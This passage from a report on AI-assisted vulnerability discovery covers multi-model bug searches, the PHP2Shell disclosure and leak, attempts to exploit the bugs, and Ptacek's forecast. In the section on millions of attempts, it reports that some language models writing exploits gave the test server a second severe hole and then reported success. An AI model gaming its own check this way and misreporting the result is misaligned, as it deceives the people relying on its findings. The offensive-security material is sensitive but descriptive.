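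Part of the difference from Anthropic's 89% may come from the method. Echo required a proof of concept, and a bug can be serious even if an automated test fails to demonstrate it. Echo's figure also pools three models, including GLM-5.3, which Echo considered the least reliable judge of what an attacker could exploit. Still, Anthropic's result came from one model, one scaffold and one group of reviewers, so others should not expect to match it.

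### Why the three models found different bugs

Of Echo's 121 issues, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three. Echo concludes that different models lead people to different weaknesses, so a defender who uses one model may miss a bug that an attacker finds with another.

The numbers don't require that explanation. Suppose the three projects contained 288 issues, and each model had a one-in-six chance of finding each of them, whatever the others found. The expected number that exactly one model finds would be

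288 × 3 × (1/6) × (5/6)² = 100.

The expected number of issues found by exactly two models would be 20, and by all three, 1.3, which is almost exactly what Echo saw. Three runs of the same model could have produced the same pattern if each run found only a sixth of the issues. To tell the two explanations apart, Echo would have to compare the overlap between models with the overlap between repeated runs of one model.

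On either explanation, the search was far from complete. If every issue were equally likely to be found, 167 of the 288 would remain unfound. The true number is probably higher, since some bugs are harder to find than others.

Cost is another reason to repeat searches. The search cost about $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. Mythos produced the most validated findings overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol led on one project and GLM-5.3 found issues the other two missed. Ten runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would cost about as much as one run of Mythos, but it is unknown whether they would find more, and the extra reports would take longer to check.

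### Bugs with no clean oracle

One of Echo's findings concerned a JavaScript package with more than 350 million downloads a month. GLM-5.3 rated it critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behaviour, not a vulnerability. After testing, Echo gave it a final rating of low. A sanitizer could not have resolved this disagreement, because it was about what the package should do.

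A logic bug breaks a rule specific to one program, which the developers may never have written down. Suppose an online shop's software lets any support worker open any customer's order. An agent can log in as a support worker, open an order and record what happened. The recording proves that the software allows this, but the shop may want its support staff to have this access, so only someone who knows the shop's policy can decide whether it is a bug.

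Written rules help where they exist, as they did for SemFuzz, though they don't prevent all false reports. Another approach is to demonstrate a result that no sensible policy would allow, such as an ordinary user gaining root rights. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, gives an example in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026). Carlini's scripts found an SQL injection in Ghost, a popular system for publishing websites. This kind of flaw lets an outsider insert commands into the site's database queries. If such a command returns the administrators' passwords, it is clearly a security flaw, and there is no need to check the documentation.

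This approach works for the most obvious bugs. Subtler ones, such as a missing permission check that should separate two kinds of employee, still need a person's judgement. Most serious flaws in web applications are of this subtler kind, so the near-perfect record on Firefox can't be assumed to hold for them.

### From false reports to too many real ones

When Ptacek wrote his essay in early 2026, open-source developers had been complaining for 18 months about large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. He thought the complaints were accurate, but he expected those reports to be replaced by a steady supply of verified, serious bugs that projects could not fix fast enough. Some of the people he spoke to were already receiving many more valid reports.

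Maintainers spend time rejecting false reports, and each valid report needs a fix, a review, tests and a release, and often changes to older versions. OpenAI acknowledged this workload when it launched Patch the Planet, and it has security engineers review findings before maintainers see them.

Axios also reported that AI bug reports were overwhelming OpenSSL's volunteers. A day later, Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, noted that open-source software relies on volunteers. Many of the reports must have been worth reading, since AISLE's system had already found many real bugs in OpenSSL.

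The AI-found bugs may also be more severe than average. A September 2026 Google analysis found that they were more likely than others to allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on someone else's machine over a network (Kovacs, 2026, *Google*). This could be because people often tell agents to start with code that handles data from the internet, as Anthropic does by ranking files, and bugs there are more likely to be reachable from outside. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models are especially good at finding dangerous bugs.

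### The PHP disclosure

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, which about 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two memory errors, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell. Either error could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that both have a severity of 9.2 out of 10.

The security company Calif found the first of two remote vulnerabilities in PHP in early August, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during an audit for Patch the Planet. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* traces related problems back to 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found a critical flaw connected with PHP's memory limit. PHP stops a request that uses too much memory. If it stops halfway through an operation, it may leave data half-updated, and code that runs afterwards may rely on that data. In 2020, a user reported that very long variables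 could exhaust the memory and prevent PHP from deleting temporary files. An outside audit found the same problem in 2024 but did not prove it was exploitable.

PHP's developers knew about the audit's finding but left it unfixed. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, quotes the PHP Foundation's explanation. Each possible fix risked breaking existing websites, creating a new way to crash servers, or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The security team decided by consensus, and only a few busy developers understood that part of the code. Nobody had shown that the bug could lead to remote code execution, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

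Calif supplied the missing demonstration. It had not expected to find anything critical, because others had already audited PHP extensively with AI. But it asked the model questions based on Esser's old research, and within days it had a way to take over a server running WordPress, the most popular system for building websites. It then found two better variants, which worked reliably against two common ways of running PHP.

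Calif said it used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model did. The earlier AI audits support this, since they lacked that history and missed the bug. But the Google-owned security company Wiz independently found both bugs some weeks later, using its own system with Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Ami Luttwak, a co-founder of Wiz, said the flaws would have been too complex to find without AI, according to the Korean news report by 정 (2026), *세계 웹사이트 해킹 주의보⋯10년 묵은 PHP 보안 결함 발견*. For one of the two bugs, his claim is true only of the exploit, because the 2024 auditors had already found the faulty behaviour but had not used it to take control of a server. The models helped with that step, and Epoch AI also found the clearest progress in exploitation. The developers had underestimated this known flaw because nobody had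 shown how much harm it could do, as happened with the ipset bug in Linux.

### Two months of secrecy and a hurried release

According to OpenAI, PHP's maintainers led work on the fixes, while Wiz, the network company Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections. The group kept the bugs secret for about eleven weeks and planned to release the fixes on October 22. On October 20, someone leaked information on an online forum, and the developers moved the release up by a day. In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) describes the process as in some ways a model of cooperation, but one that broke down at the decisive moment.

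Secrecy may have failed even earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to October 17. Those attackers may have heard of the bugs or found them independently. Independent discovery could still be likely despite Echo's low overlap between models, because repeated runs raise the odds. If one run has a one-in-six chance of finding a bug, 20 runs have a 97% chance, so two teams that each make 20 runs will probably both find it.

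Before the fix was available, the EU's and Britain's cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to take affected systems offline. Some government sites, a few of Wikipedia's services and the forum 4chan went offline. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed. Many servers also ran outdated versions of PHP.

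OpenAI used the experience to propose a procedure for similar cases, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out in five stages:

1. The maintainers and a few researchers confirm the bug, build a fix and have models look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that protect many others, such as hosting companies, get early notice.
3. Governments join the preparations.
4. Once the plans are settled, the maintainers inform more distributors and operators.
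5. After the release, everyone involved helps users to install the fix.

The maintainers decide who learns what and when. This is almost the reverse of Linux's new rules, which treat a bug found with AI as public from the start. PHP's case offers evidence for both approaches. Early notice gave Cloudflare time to prepare filters for malicious traffic. But a leak becomes more likely as more people hear of a bug in advance, and attackers can use the same models during that time. OpenAI asks how long the secret period should be, how to repair old versions that no longer receive updates, and whether governments should be allowed to use a vulnerability to patch systems they own but can no longer log in to.

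### Millions of attempts and few successes

The widespread break-ins that people had feared did not happen in the first days. On October 22, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded.

Taylor (2026), in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*, found thousands of supposed proofs of concept online within hours, but said that none worked on an ordinary PHP server. Many attackers were relying on such exploits. In some cases, the language model that wrote the exploit had also given the test server a second, severe hole, and then reported success. An exploit is a reliable check on a finding only if the agent can't alter the machine it attacks.

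James Pavur, a security researcher, tested how much AI helped unskilled attackers by putting the key to $500 of bitcoin on an unpatched server and inviting anyone to steal it. In *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com* (2026), he estimates that tens of thousands of people tried. PHP crashed roughly 2,000 times over about 26 hours, but only two people started the program that could read the key, and only one of them obtained it. That person had tailored an exploit to the server's exact configuration.

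Pavur concludes that the vulnerability was real, but that relatively unskilled people using AI could not yet exploit bugs of this kind. The experiment supports this fairly well, but the server was badly overloaded, which may have ruined some good attempts, and anyone with a reliable exploit could have earned far more than $500 elsewhere.

Experts did better. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, the chief executive of Trail of Bits said the company had an unreleased exploit that worked on standard servers under load. Attackers succeeded 35 times on decoy servers run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity, which he had deliberately configured to be easy to exploit. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim that attackers had used the bugs against a European government agency.

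The first week after a disclosure is a poor guide to the total damage, because attackers keep improving their exploits while the number of unpatched servers falls more and more slowly. At the end of October, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. That judgment may have been premature, since five days later Ferreira (2026) reported in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a new chained exploit was "ravaging" servers.

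### Ptacek's forecast

Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities professionally, predicted several months before the PHP disclosure that coding agents would transform exploit development within months. He expected a large part of important vulnerability research, perhaps most of it, to consist of pointing an agent at source code and typing "find me zero days".

In Ptacek's account, a researcher recognises a known type of bug, then works out whether an attacker can reach and exploit it. He argues that a language model has learned the documented types of bug and a great deal about how common programs fit together, and that it can test whether an exploit works and keep trying indefinitely. Carlini's simple method of running one agent per file seemed to confirm this. Ptacek says almost every report that passed the final check was right, even though the agents used none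 of the specialised analysis tools he had expected them to need.

He worries most about software that nobody has bothered to attack. Expert attention was scarce, so the best researchers concentrated on browsers and phones, where an exploit is worth the most. Obscurity partly protected hospital databases, routers and printers. If expert attention becomes plentiful, attackers can try everything. Browsers and phones update themselves, but someone may have to update each of the other devices in person.

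Ptacek discussed the forecast with other veteran researchers. None disputed its direction, but two raised technical objections. One, who works for a large software company, expected layered defences to keep exploitation difficult even when bugs are easy to find. This researcher also thought that people who combine agents with formal methods and program analysis would still get the best results. The other pointed out that agents mostly recombine published techniques, and many of the best have never been published.

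Later events support the forecast more for finding bugs than for exploiting them. OpenAI's Linux search found hundreds of serious flaws. Some of its exploits used techniques new to outside experts, which weakens the objection about unpublished methods. The objection about layered defences has held up better. Mythos Preview could not exploit Linux over a network, and nearly everyone who attacked Pavur's server failed, even with the source code, a public description of the bugs and an AI model.

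Calif's researchers also wrote that no model could yet find "all bugs" from a simple prompt, and their own discovery depended on remembering a flaw from 2004. Knowing that history may not remain an advantage, because Calif has now published it and the next model can learn it.

Ptacek also feared that a series of attacks on hospitals would lead politicians to restrict vulnerability research. He argued that such rules would burden defenders most, since he expected unregulated open models to have the same abilities within about nine months. A friend who works on policy thought he was too pessimistic and pointed to the failure of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI.
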